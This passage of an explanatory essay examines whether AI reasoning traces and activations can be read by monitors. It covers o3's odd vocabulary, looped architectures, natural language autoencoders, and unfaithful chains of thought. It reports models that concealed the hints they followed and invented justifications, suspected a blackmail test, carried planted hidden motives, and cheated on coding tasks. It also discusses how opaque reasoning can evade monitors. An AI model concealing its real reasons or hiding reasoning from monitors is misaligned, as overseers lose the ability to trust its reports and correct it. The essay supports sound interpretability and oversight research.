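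Jose called this "pretty convincing" and agreed that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He also said the grader had scored some traces too high when they were readable but hard to follow. He thought the results for QwQ probably depended less on the server, though he wasn't confident.

The rerun doesn't show that illegible text is useless. Jose pointed out that such text might help a model more than writing nothing, even if readable reasoning would help more. nostalgebraist agreed and said the rerun hadn't tested this. The rerun also provides little evidence about o3, which OpenAI runs itself.

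### Asking o3 to explain its words

To find out what o3's words mean, nostalgebraist asked o3 itself, giving it the phrase "marinade parted illusions overshadow vantage purposely Myself disclaim" and telling it to think until it had worked out the meaning.

o3 treated the phrase as a puzzle. It counted letters, tried synonyms and looked for a hidden message in the initials. Then it suggested that the phrase was nonsense, and in the middle of saying so it began to repeat the phrase itself. It went round this loop 14 times, added "(lol)" and went back to looking for a code. Several similar loops followed. It never remarked that it was writing the very phrase it was trying to explain.

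nostalgebraist takes this as some evidence that the words have no function. Schoen thinks it proves little. o3 seems to treat text in a user's message differently from text in its own reasoning, so it might be able to use a word in its reasoning and still be baffled by it in a message. He says that if you ask the model in a chat why it keeps writing "illusions", it will sincerely deny having used the word.

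But o3 also failed to recognise the phrase while repeating it in its own reasoning, which makes Schoen's reply less convincing. A model might use a word correctly without being able to explain it, as most English speakers do with "the", but those speakers would at least recognise the word as their own. o3's confusion is therefore slight evidence against the shorthand view, and stronger evidence against relying on o3 to explain what its words mean.

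In a different experiment, a tester inserted o3's odd words into a request for a new kind of sudoku. o3 ignored them but commented on other random words in the same positions, which suggested that it treated its own vocabulary differently. When a second tester repeated the experiment, o3 barely reacted to the ordinary random words either. Both testers could see only a summary of o3's reasoning, so the experiment is weak evidence either way.

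### Deleting, replacing and sharing the words

Editing the trace, as the experimenters did with "ruk", would be more informative. The simplest edit is to delete the odd words. Schoen expects deleting fifty repetitions of "marinade illusions" would make little difference, but deleting "Redwood" or "Myself" from a sentence where the model seems to be using it would do harm.

Jose found that accuracy fell when a model had to answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning. This suggests that the illegible parts were useful, but not necessarily that they meant anything. Deleting them also left the model with less text, and with text unlike what it normally writes, and either change could have lowered its accuracy. A fairer test would include a comparison in which the same amount of ordinary text is deleted from other traces.

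In another of Jose's experiments, a model answered 100 questions 100 times each. Overall, its more legible attempts were barely more accurate than its less legible ones. This is compatible with the first result, because the model may depend on whatever it has written, readable or not, without doing better when the text is strange.

Replacing a word can reveal more than deleting it. Suppose a model writes "watchers might check" and then decides not to falsify a log. Researchers could rerun it from that point with "graders" in place of "watchers", and then with "birds". If the model still behaves honestly with "graders" but falsifies the log with "birds", "watchers" probably contributes the idea of someone checking. If neither replacement changes the decision, "watchers" probably doesn't influence it.

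Researchers could replace a string like "vantage illusions parted" with synonyms, and then with a row of dots of the same length. If the model performs just as well with the dots, the words may be meaningless filler that only gives it more steps to compute. If it performs well only with the original string, the words might carry specific information, or the unfamiliar replacements might disrupt the model. Researchers could distinguish these two explanations by training the model to use a new string everywhere in place of the old one.

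Another test is to give the trace to a different model. If the second model solves more problems with the odd words than without them, the words help it too. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) studies whether weaker models can use a stronger model's reasoning. A weaker model's failure is harder to interpret, because it might not be able to follow the argument in plain English either.

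Researchers could also test a translation by replacing a strange passage with its proposed English version. If the model still does as well and makes the same choices, the translation has probably kept what mattered. Schoen has said he would like to see experiments that train a model to rewrite drifted traces in this way.

Outsiders can't run these tests on o3, because OpenAI doesn't let them edit its reasoning. They could test a downloadable model with the same vocabulary, but Schoen and colleagues didn't find that vocabulary in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is downloadable. So even if o3's words have a meaning, outsiders may not have enough evidence to translate them.

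### Newer models

METR published excerpts of reasoning from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that contain some of the words that o3 uses often, including "marinade" and "illusions". Apollo Research found that characters from outside the Latin alphabet made up 0.55% of the reasoning tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from 2026, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5.

The foreign words often made sense as replacements for English ones. A monitor that can read the languages can translate them, so they don't make the trace untranslatable even in practice. But Apollo also found that they were more common when the model's reasoning had degenerated into loops.

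Anthropic's models had a reputation for clear reasoning, but the reasoning of its newer ones is harder to read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, released in June, describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser than before, with more jargon and rare passages that are almost completely illegible. The worst examples came from a card puzzle during training. The model would begin in ordinary language, then gradually switch to invented jargon, odd punctuation and emojis. It typically returned to a more normal style shortly before using a tool or replying to a person.

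A clear reply therefore does not guarantee a clear trace. A clear trace is not always informative either, because some models can control what their reasoning contains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks that model among the most capable Anthropic has tested at doing so.

Anthropic published part of a card-puzzle trace as an extreme example of illegibility, but a patient reader can make sense of some of it. Mythos 5 lists the six of spades, followed by "+2", then the six of spades and the nine of hearts, followed by "+1". When it adds the four of clubs, it writes "FULL". This looks like a record of three spaces where a player can put cards aside, with the number still free after each move.

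Another line supports this reading. It lists four cards together, followed by "FOUR" and a row of skull emojis. If there are only three spaces, four cards won't fit, and the skulls would mark the move as impossible. Skulls also appear beside several other moves that the model seems to rule out.

The same trace contains "verdammt", German for "damn", and a long "AAAAAAAAAAAARGH". Other models also swear. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) quotes Connor Frank, who wrote a report on the subject: "Models swear when stuck, and mostly to themselves." A monitor could use swearing to predict failure without translating the rest of the trace.

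A researcher could check a translation of "+2" and "FULL" by comparing the trace with the puzzle's rules and the positions of the cards. A translation of "illusions" is much harder to check when o3 is reasoning about whether to deceive someone, because there is no similar set of facts to compare the trace with.

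## Can reasoning carried out in numbers be put into words?

Odd words like "illusions" at least appear in a model's trace, so a reader knows what to translate. With neuralese she has only activations, each a list of thousands of numbers. The name comes from *Translating Neuralese* by Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), who studied AI agents that learned to cooperate by sending each other lists of numbers. In one game, two cars that couldn't see each other had to cross an intersection. They could coordinate by exchanging numbers, but an observer couldn't easily tell whether a car was sending its position or only signalling that it was entering the intersection.

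### The same belief in a listener

Andreas and colleagues also had records of people playing such games. They decided that a machine message and a human phrase mean the same thing if both would give a listener the same beliefs about the sender's situation. They couldn't just pair each machine message with what people said in the same situation, because people might have chosen to mention something else.

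Let β(*z*, *x*) stand for those beliefs: the probability that a listener who sees *x* and receives message *z* should give to each thing the sender might be seeing. The best translation of *z* is the phrase *z*′ with the lowest value of

> q(*z*, *z*′) = E[ D( β(*z*, *x*) ‖ β(*z*′, *x*) ) ]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of beliefs match and grows as they differ more. E is an average over the situations in which the messages are likely to occur.

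Suppose the sender is equally likely to see a large triangle, a large hexagon or a small octagon. The machine language has a separate message for each, but the human language has only two words, "few" for shapes with few sides and "many" for shapes with many. The machine sends its message for the hexagon.

| Message | Triangle | Hexagon | Octagon | Divergence from the machine's message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
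| Machine's message | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "many" | 0 | ½ | ½ | ln 2, or about 0.69 |
| "few" | 1 | 0 | 0 | infinite |

The best translation is therefore "many". It loses some information, but it doesn't mislead.

Now suppose the listener has to pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. "Few" would make him pull the right lever, because the only shape with few sides is large, but "many" would leave him guessing. If the best translation were the one that produced the right action, we would have to tell him "few", which is false. Andreas and colleagues rejected that standard because they wanted people to understand the machine, and a monitor needs to understand it too.

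They proved that a translation that preserves beliefs limits how much reward the listener can lose. If q is at most D, a listener who acts sensibly on the translation loses at most √(2D) of the reward on average, where the reward runs from 0 to 1. With D = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2. But for the hexagon, √(2 × 0.69) is about 1.18, more than the whole reward, so the bound guarantees nothing. The bound is useful only when the human language already has a close equivalent.

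The criterion works well in games because the researchers know what situations can arise. Nobody has a list of what a model might be representing while it decides what to tell a shop owner about returned goods. A method for reading the model's activations therefore has to discover their possible meanings as well as choose among them.

### Why more reasoning may go unwritten

Monitors have mostly managed without such a method, because an ordinary transformer can send intermediate results back to its first layer only by writing them down. In early September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique called recurrent depth, or looping, which weakens that constraint. A looped model feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block before it writes anything. Raschka's *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* gives the example of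 Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its 22 layers twice and so acts like a model with 44.

Looped models are attractive because they can use less computing power. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* that studies have found they can match ordinary models with 50% to 90% less.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that GPT-4, released in 2023, could do only a little reasoning in a single step. If Astra can do at most twice as much, it still has to write down much of its reasoning.

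Looping doesn't necessarily make a model deeper than its competitors, which is a reasonable answer to the claim that Astra thinks mainly in neuralese. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* counts a looped model's depth as the depth of one pass multiplied by the number of passes, so 60 layers run twice are about as deep as 120 layers run once. But the paper estimates that even doubling the depth would equal years of growth in depth under the usual design.

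Critics worried more about future models. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who points out that the number of loops might be a "dial" that OpenAI has set low and could easily turn up. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* adds that in some looped designs, the early passes for one token can use states that earlier tokens reached only in their later passes. Unwritten reasoning could then continue from token to token while the model wrote filler, so limiting the depth of each step wouldn't limit the depth of the reasoning as a whole.

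Looping might also make the reasoning easier to translate. A commenter on the post that quotes Greenblatt suggests that reusing the same layers could keep the intermediate states close to words, because each pass has to leave a state the model could turn into text.

Redwood Research notes that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of OpenAI's earlier models. It considers the cause unclear, though greater depth may have contributed. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published a few days after the report, Pachocki (2026) says that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing", for reasons that don't depend on looping. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and tools, which training has to supervise. They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they have become much smarter even when they write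 no reasoning. He hopes that monitors with direct access to a model's activations will help. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) also reports that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### From an activation to English and back

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a method that needs neither a list of situations nor a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to describe its activations and to recover them from the descriptions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works as follows:

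1. The researchers run the original model on some text and record one activation from a layer about two thirds of the way up.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives this activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt, which asks it to describe what the activation means. It writes four or five short passages.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and produces a new list of numbers.
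4. The squared distance between the new list and the original activation is the error. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce it, and uses reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

Both copies first train on guesses from another model, Claude Opus 4.5. It reads pieces of text and guesses what a model would be "thinking about" where each one breaks off. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from them.

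Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

> FVE = 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖²

Here *h* is the original activation, *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average of the activations. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If the average gave an error of 0.5 and the NLA gave an error of 0.15, the NLA would score 0.7. The preparation alone typically produced scores of 0.3 to 0.4. After full training, the NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

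The team also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which it normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". The NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description, then used the reconstructor to turn the original and edited versions into activations. They added the difference between these activations to the model's own activation at the line break.

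This worked about half the time. The model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". Some lines were odd, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat".

The edit might just have made the model more likely to say "mouse", whatever it had been planning. Another experiment avoids this problem. The team asked the model for an odd number but told it in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward. It nearly always gave an even number. When the team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit mentioned no particular number.

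This is good evidence that the words affect the reconstruction roughly as their English meaning would suggest. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that it doesn't show that the original state was a *belief* about rewards. Inserting the difference might work like adding a sentence to the prompt, and the state might instead represent the instructions or a leaning towards a certain answer.

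### What a round trip can test

Suppose one translator puts an English letter into Hungarian and a second translates it back. If the letter comes back intact, the Hungarian is probably accurate. But if the two translators had privately agreed to use the Hungarian word for "cat" to mean "dog", the letter would still come back intact, and a Hungarian reader would misunderstand the translation.

An NLA's two copies train together, so they could develop an agreement like this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or to relate to the activation's content. In early experiments without the preparation, the text in some runs became garbled while the reconstructions continued to improve. A round trip can therefore succeed through text that no person understands. By the 2017 criterion, such text is not a translation, because it gives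 a human listener no beliefs about the model.

In a stricter test of the finished NLAs, the team paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse. If the two copies had been passing hidden information through the exact choice or order of words, these changes should have destroyed it. The reconstructor must have relied mostly on what the passages would convey to any reader.

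But a code can survive translation into French if it uses false statements instead of strange wording. If "Portuguese" always stood for "Latin American", the French word for "Portuguese" could stand for it too. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested how well false statements would work as a code. They prepared an NLA for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using guesses they had told Claude to make false. For example, given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the art came from Portuguese fishing villages.

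| | Normal preparation | False preparation |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before reinforcement learning | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims that were true of the text, at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

One of the two NLAs made true claims about ten times as often as the other, but they finished with almost the same score, so a high score evidently doesn't mean the description is true.

This doesn't prove that the false statements carried a code. Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, even when it got everything else wrong. Another NLA that Zhang and Turner prepared using only the final paragraph of each guess still reached 0.67. A few true words, rather than the false claims, may account for most of the result.

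Training removes some useless text. Zhang and Turner trained the verbalizer to end every description with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", and the sentence disappeared within the first 12% of reinforcement learning. Because it was always the same, it carried no information about the activation and took up space. A false statement that varies with the activation can help the reconstructor, so training won't necessarily remove it.

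The best way to detect a private code between a verbalizer and its reconstructor is to swap in a reconstructor that has never seen the verbalizer's output. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) did this with small NLAs trained on artificial stories and market scenes, for which every fact was known. In all five ordinary training runs, the original reconstructor came to depend on some false wording. The replacement mostly couldn't use this code. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims remained useful.

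Dingeto found a different weakness in an NLA that Anthropic had released for Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing a specific claim with a false one noticeably affected the reconstruction for only about 2% of claims. That figure is a lower bound because the test misses some claims that matter, but the score seems to depend mainly on the gist.

The French test by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues kept the original reconstructor, so it couldn't reveal a code of the kind Dingeto found. For a similar reason, Redwood Research doesn't count the text of a heavily trained NLA as a readable step in a model's reasoning. A model could appear to reason in English while using the words to encode its activations.

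### Kings, surnames and beliefs

NLAs often confabulate. For example, a description of an activation from a text about a historical dynasty may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model check the claims in their descriptions against the original text. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about other details. Claims that recurred in descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Anthropic's researchers therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes and give little weight to any single detail.

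They had expected training to reduce confabulation, because deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the rate stayed roughly flat. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs on three openly available models and found that confabulation rose as the reconstructions improved. In four NLAs that Anthropic had released, more than 75% of claims were either unsupported or contradicted by the text.

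One of their examples suggests how a false description can still be useful. In the text, the performer Jonn Hart's real name was given as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA produced "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three names are wrong, but each surname contains the "ell" of "Grizzell", and the description was right that the passage was about a person's real name.

Lek and colleagues also gave the descriptions to a separate model that hadn't seen the original text. It picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. This test comes closer to the 2017 criterion than a round trip does, because it measures what an independent reader can learn. The descriptions are informative by that measure, even though most of their individual claims are unreliable.

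The 75% figure may overcount mistranslations. A model reading about one king might internally represent another from the same dynasty. A description that named the second king would then be unsupported by the text but true of the activation. This is unlikely to explain "Scott Gellell", however.

Claims about what the model believes or intends are harder to check, because they can't be confirmed or ruled out from the original text. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer. An NLA description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me", although the model had written nothing like this in that trace.

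Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested such claims indirectly. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model suspected a test more often in real tests than in ordinary use, and usually less often when researchers made the tests more realistic. Pushing the model's activations towards or away from this suspicion also changed the descriptions as expected. Šekrst and Geld reply that all this would also happen if the model's internal state only tracked how artificial the prompt looked. The experiments suggest that the NLA detects something relevant, but they can't show that the model believes it is being tested.

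The blackmail test also provided something close to a bilingual text, because the model wrote down its suspicion in some traces. The NLA's descriptions of the tokens next to those statements didn't mention the suspicion. It may have been present at another layer, but NLA descriptions that don't mention suspicion aren't evidence that a model suspects nothing.

Independent evidence has sometimes confirmed what an NLA found. Early versions of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it replied. Researchers then found faulty training data that paired translated English prompts with untranslated replies. In a separate test, Anthropic gave an AI investigator a model in which researchers had planted a hidden motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026)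 reports that the investigator, without access to the training data, found the motive 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one.

NLA descriptions were less useful in a harder test. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI predictor could tell if a particular edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. In one case, a model misstated the range of a random number function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The predictor did no better with NLA descriptions than with the transcript alone. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on the original NLA paper, so they had no obvious reason to want this result.

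The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature that an edit changed and the behaviour, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that made a difference. This doesn't prove that the descriptions were wrong, because an accurate translation needn't explain what a model does. However, an investigator who wants to know *why* a model did something would still need other evidence.

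### The unexplained 20% to 40%

The best of these NLAs left about a fifth of the variance unexplained, and others left up to two fifths. Some of that variance could be detail that doesn't affect the model's reasoning, and some is probably due to too little training, since scores were still rising slowly as training continued. The descriptions are also under 500 tokens long, while an exact description of a large activation can take several thousand.

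The verbalizer's output may also omit information it could have included. In Dingeto's market scenes, a simple program could extract certain facts from the activations 55% to 72% of the time, but those facts appeared correctly in the verbalizer's output only 15% to 26% of the time.

Lek and colleagues identified information that the usual training can't reward. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, and the verbalizer correctly describes it as horizontal. The reconstructor must still output a single direction. If it outputs "right", it is exactly correct half the time and points the opposite way the other half, so its average squared error is the same as without the description. Training therefore doesn't reward the verbalizer for including "horizontal", even though it is true and informative. When Lek and colleagues changed the training to reward such information,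 the share of unsupported or contradicted claims for one model fell from 78% to 61%, with little change in how useful the descriptions were.

The remainder might also include information that a model can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that a model with a backdoor (a hidden trigger for some behaviour) may be unable to state the trigger even when researchers can detect it by other means. Concepts that English lacks could also be hard to verbalize. But a backdoor that researchers can detect and describe isn't untranslatable, so a verbalizer's failure to mention something doesn't show that it can't be put into words.

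The percentage doesn't measure how important the missing part is. Variance measures how much the numbers vary, and a small difference in the numbers could separate a plan to tell the truth from a plan to lie. A score of 0.7 also doesn't mean that the NLA has translated 70% of the content. The Opus 4.6 NLA scored 0.61, lower than Zhang and Turner's 0.70, but its claims were accurate much more often.

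Researchers could replace an activation with its reconstruction while the model works on a problem. If the model still reasons the same way, the part missing from the reconstruction probably didn't matter for that problem. If its answer changes, they could restore pieces of the missing part until the original answer returns, then try to describe whichever piece made the difference.

Even then, an NLA describes only a single activation at a single layer, whereas a line of reasoning passes through many activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens, so a monitor reading a long trace would have to choose which tokens to run it on.

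## Does charitable reading find meaning that is not there?

An autoencoder can write fluent English about a king who never appears in the text. People who interpret reasoning traces can make the same kind of mistake, and the principle of charity makes it more likely. Interpreters can use the principle to understand a speaker, but not to establish that there is one. Davidson held that if we can't find a largely sensible reading of a creature's noises, we have no reason to count them as speech. It doesn't follow that noises with a sensible reading are speech, because a determined reader can find one for almost anything.

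Suppose a program picks six words at random from a warehouse manual: "count, night, move, quiet, ledger, owner". Someone who believes a model in charge of the stock wrote them might conclude that the model plans to move goods at night and quietly change the ledger before the owner counts them. A less suspicious reader might conclude that the model will count the goods at night, when the warehouse is quiet, and enter in the ledger whatever it moved for the owner. Both readings use every word and attribute rational behavior to a writer that does not exist.

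The suspicious reader has read a plot into fragments. A charitable reader can make the opposite mistake and credit a system with good reasons it didn't have, which can make an unreliable system look sound.

### Good reasons the model did not have

In 2025, Anthropic asked two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option. When a hint changed a model's answer, the researchers checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer, on average, than those that mentioned it.

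Anthropic then trained models on questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded the models for giving those answers. The models learned to follow the hints more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. They often made up a justification instead. In Anthropic's illustration, the question is which of four things increases the risk of cancer, and a hint points to fish. The model writes a long argument that fish is correct and never mentions the hint.

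A charitable reader would conclude that the model chose fish because of that argument. The argument is coherent and would give a rational person grounds for the answer, as Lewis's rationalization constraint requires. But the model would have chosen something else without the hint, so the reader would be wrong about why it chose fish.

Later studies found that many models mention hints more often. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced the answer. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its reply, and in 11.8% it acknowledged it in neither. Someone who read only the replies would therefore have missed the hint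 about two thirds of the time.

A trace that omits the hint may still contain reasoning that the model used. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) found that hints a model never mentioned could still change its answer through the written reasoning. A hint might lead the model to write an argument for fish, and the argument might then lead it to answer "fish". The charitable reader would then correctly conclude that the argument affected the answer, and would miss only that the hint prompted the argument. The same paper found that models mentioned hints much more often when they had more room to write, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

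Crediting a model with reasons it didn't have can do practical harm. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to trust answers they couldn't check. Those who also saw the reasoning trace, or a summary of it, were more likely to accept wrong answers than those who saw only the answer.

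### Search records from the wrong maze

In a 2026 machine learning conference paper, Kambhampati and colleagues object to reading traces as thought. They accept that writing text before an answer helps a model, but they see little evidence that the text means to the model what it means to a reader. People who write "aha" have usually just realised something, whereas a model may write it only because people write it at similar points. The researchers compare readers who find significance in such phrases to people describing what they see in a Rorschach inkblot.

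Ordinary English is too ambiguous to settle this, so Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues used a notation in which every mark has an exact meaning (*Beyond Semantics*, 2025). They trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Each of the 500,000 training examples contained a maze, a record of a search through it and a correct path.

The records came from A\*, a standard search algorithm. A\* repeatedly explores the cell with the lowest value of

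> f = g + h

where g is the distance travelled from the start and h is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. A line such as "close 4 7 c9 c12" means that the search has finished with the cell at column 4, row 7, which is 9 steps from the start and about 12 from the goal. A program can check every line against the maze, for instance by noticing that the search has walked through a wall.

The researchers trained a second model on the same mazes and paths but paired each maze with the search record from a different maze. They trained a third model on mazes and paths alone. They then tested all three on new mazes of the kind used in training, which have no loops, and on cave-like mazes with loops.

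| Records in the training data | Familiar mazes solved | Solved familiar mazes with a valid search record | Cave-like mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Swapped between mazes | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |

The model trained on swapped records did slightly better on familiar mazes than the one trained on correct records, although it never wrote a valid search of the maze it was given. Someone who knew the notation but hadn't seen the maze could translate each line of its record correctly, but would naturally and wrongly conclude that the model had found its path by searching.

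The experiment shows that a trace can help a model without being about the problem, but not that a relevant trace does nothing. The model trained on correct traces nearly always wrote valid ones when it solved a familiar maze, and it may well have used them. To find out, researchers could change a few cells in one of its traces and check whether its path changed too.

An invalid record also isn't necessarily empty, because the swapped model wrote its own records and could in principle have put information about the maze into them in a form the checking program wouldn't recognise. Researchers could test this by replacing its record for one maze with a record it had written for another. If it solved mazes just as well, that would rule out this possibility.

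Further training sometimes weakened the link between records and answers. Valmeekam and colleagues first trained a model on cave-like mazes with correct records, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths. The share of such mazes it solved rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its solutions with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the model trained on mazes without loops, the share of valid records stayed at about 98%. Rewarding only the answer can therefore make records less accurate, though it doesn't always. When it does, a reader who learned the notation before the training could not tell this from the answers, because they improved.

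### Deleting half the steps

Traces in ordinary English can also contain steps that don't affect the model's answer. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much each step of a trace affected a model's answer to mathematics problems. They interrupted the model just after the step, asked for its answer, and recorded the probability it gave to the answer it had reached with the full trace. Then they slightly changed the numbers in the step and recorded the probability again.

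They made this comparison twice. The first time, they left the earlier steps alone, and the change in probability, *N*, showed whether the model needed the step. The second time, they had also changed the numbers in all the earlier steps, and the change, *S*, showed whether the step could lead the model to the answer without their support. The step's score is the average size of the two changes:

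> TTS = ½ ( |*N*| + |*S*| )

Suppose that changing a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.88 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.50 to 0.20 when they aren't. The step's score is the average of the two drops, ½ (0.02 + 0.30) = 0.16. The first drop is small because the model also had the step's information from elsewhere, so that comparison alone would wrongly suggest that the step hardly matters.

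Zhao and colleagues called a step "decorative" if it scored 0.005 or less. Decorative steps made up nearly 60% of the reasoning in one model, Qwen3.6-35B, and about 30% to 35% in two larger ones. In some of them, the model appeared to check its own work. One such check contained the right figure, but the model did not use it and gave a wrong answer. A charitable reader would expect anyone who had just worked out the right figure to use it.

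Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that researchers could remove half the steps with barely any loss of performance. The steps they removed were the half with the lowest scores. When Zhao and colleagues removed the highest-scoring steps instead, accuracy fell quickly. The traces therefore mixed steps that accuracy depended on with steps that contributed little but looked useful to a reader.

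An idle step can still have a meaning. If a model writes "12 × 7 = 84" and never uses the result, the line is a true statement about multiplication, and anyone can translate it. But it would be a mistake to include it in an explanation of how the model got its answer.

### How far the sceptical results go

A trace can be informative even if it leaves out some steps and includes others that don't affect the result. Someone reading a ship's log can learn that the captain turned back even if the log omits most of the voyage. In the experiment by Baker and colleagues, a monitor caught far more of a model's cheating on coding tasks when it read the chain of thought as well as the code. The monitor couldn't have gained that much from text unconnected to what the model was doing.

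Kambhampati and colleagues recommend that researchers stop looking for meaning in traces, and that people who need to trust an answer verify it directly. This is good advice for someone with a maze or a proof to check, but less helpful to a monitor who wants to know whether a model is about to do something harmful, since there may be no answer to verify until it is too late.

The results for small models may also not apply to the largest ones. The maze models had about 380 million parameters and a vocabulary of 944 tokens. Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results for a model with 8 billion parameters that had already learned from ordinary text, but leading models are much larger than that. All the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings might not apply to the newest systems.

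Outsiders can't easily check, because the leading American companies don't publish their models' raw traces. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the company's model "is reasoning like a human would" and that people could look at the chain of thought behind its solution to a famous geometry problem. OpenAI had released only a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. The summary may be accurate, but an over-charitable reader would smooth out gaps when rewriting, so nobody can judge from it how coherent the original was.

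*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that models' imitation of human reasoning is itself a kind of reasoning, because going through the steps a person would take can produce new information. This seems right for the steps that an answer depends on, but it doesn't help a reader tell which steps those are.

Finally, as Korbak and colleagues argued, a model has to write down intermediate results if a task is long enough. Anthropic acknowledged that its hint questions weren't hard enough to require written reasoning, and that on harder ones a model might have to mention its real reasons. The mazes evidently didn't require a relevant record either, at least if the swapped model hid nothing in the record it wrote.

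Arav Dhoot tested this idea on 11 models in 2026. Models followed simple hints without disclosing it at a rate well above the baseline, but they followed hints that required some computation at only about the baseline rate. This fits the view that unfaithful traces are mostly a problem on easy tasks. The result is only mildly reassuring, though, because a model that rarely uses complicated hints has few chances to use one without disclosing it.

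Dhoot also quotes a trace in which Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the answer was A and then wrote, "Let me reconsider the biology to justify D." The trace itself contains evidence that the reasons came after the choice. A reader looking for good reasons might overlook that line and remember only the biological argument.

### Nim and his trainers

Scientists have read too much into a non-human's messages before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language with research on whether AI systems scheme, or covertly pursue goals their developers don't want.

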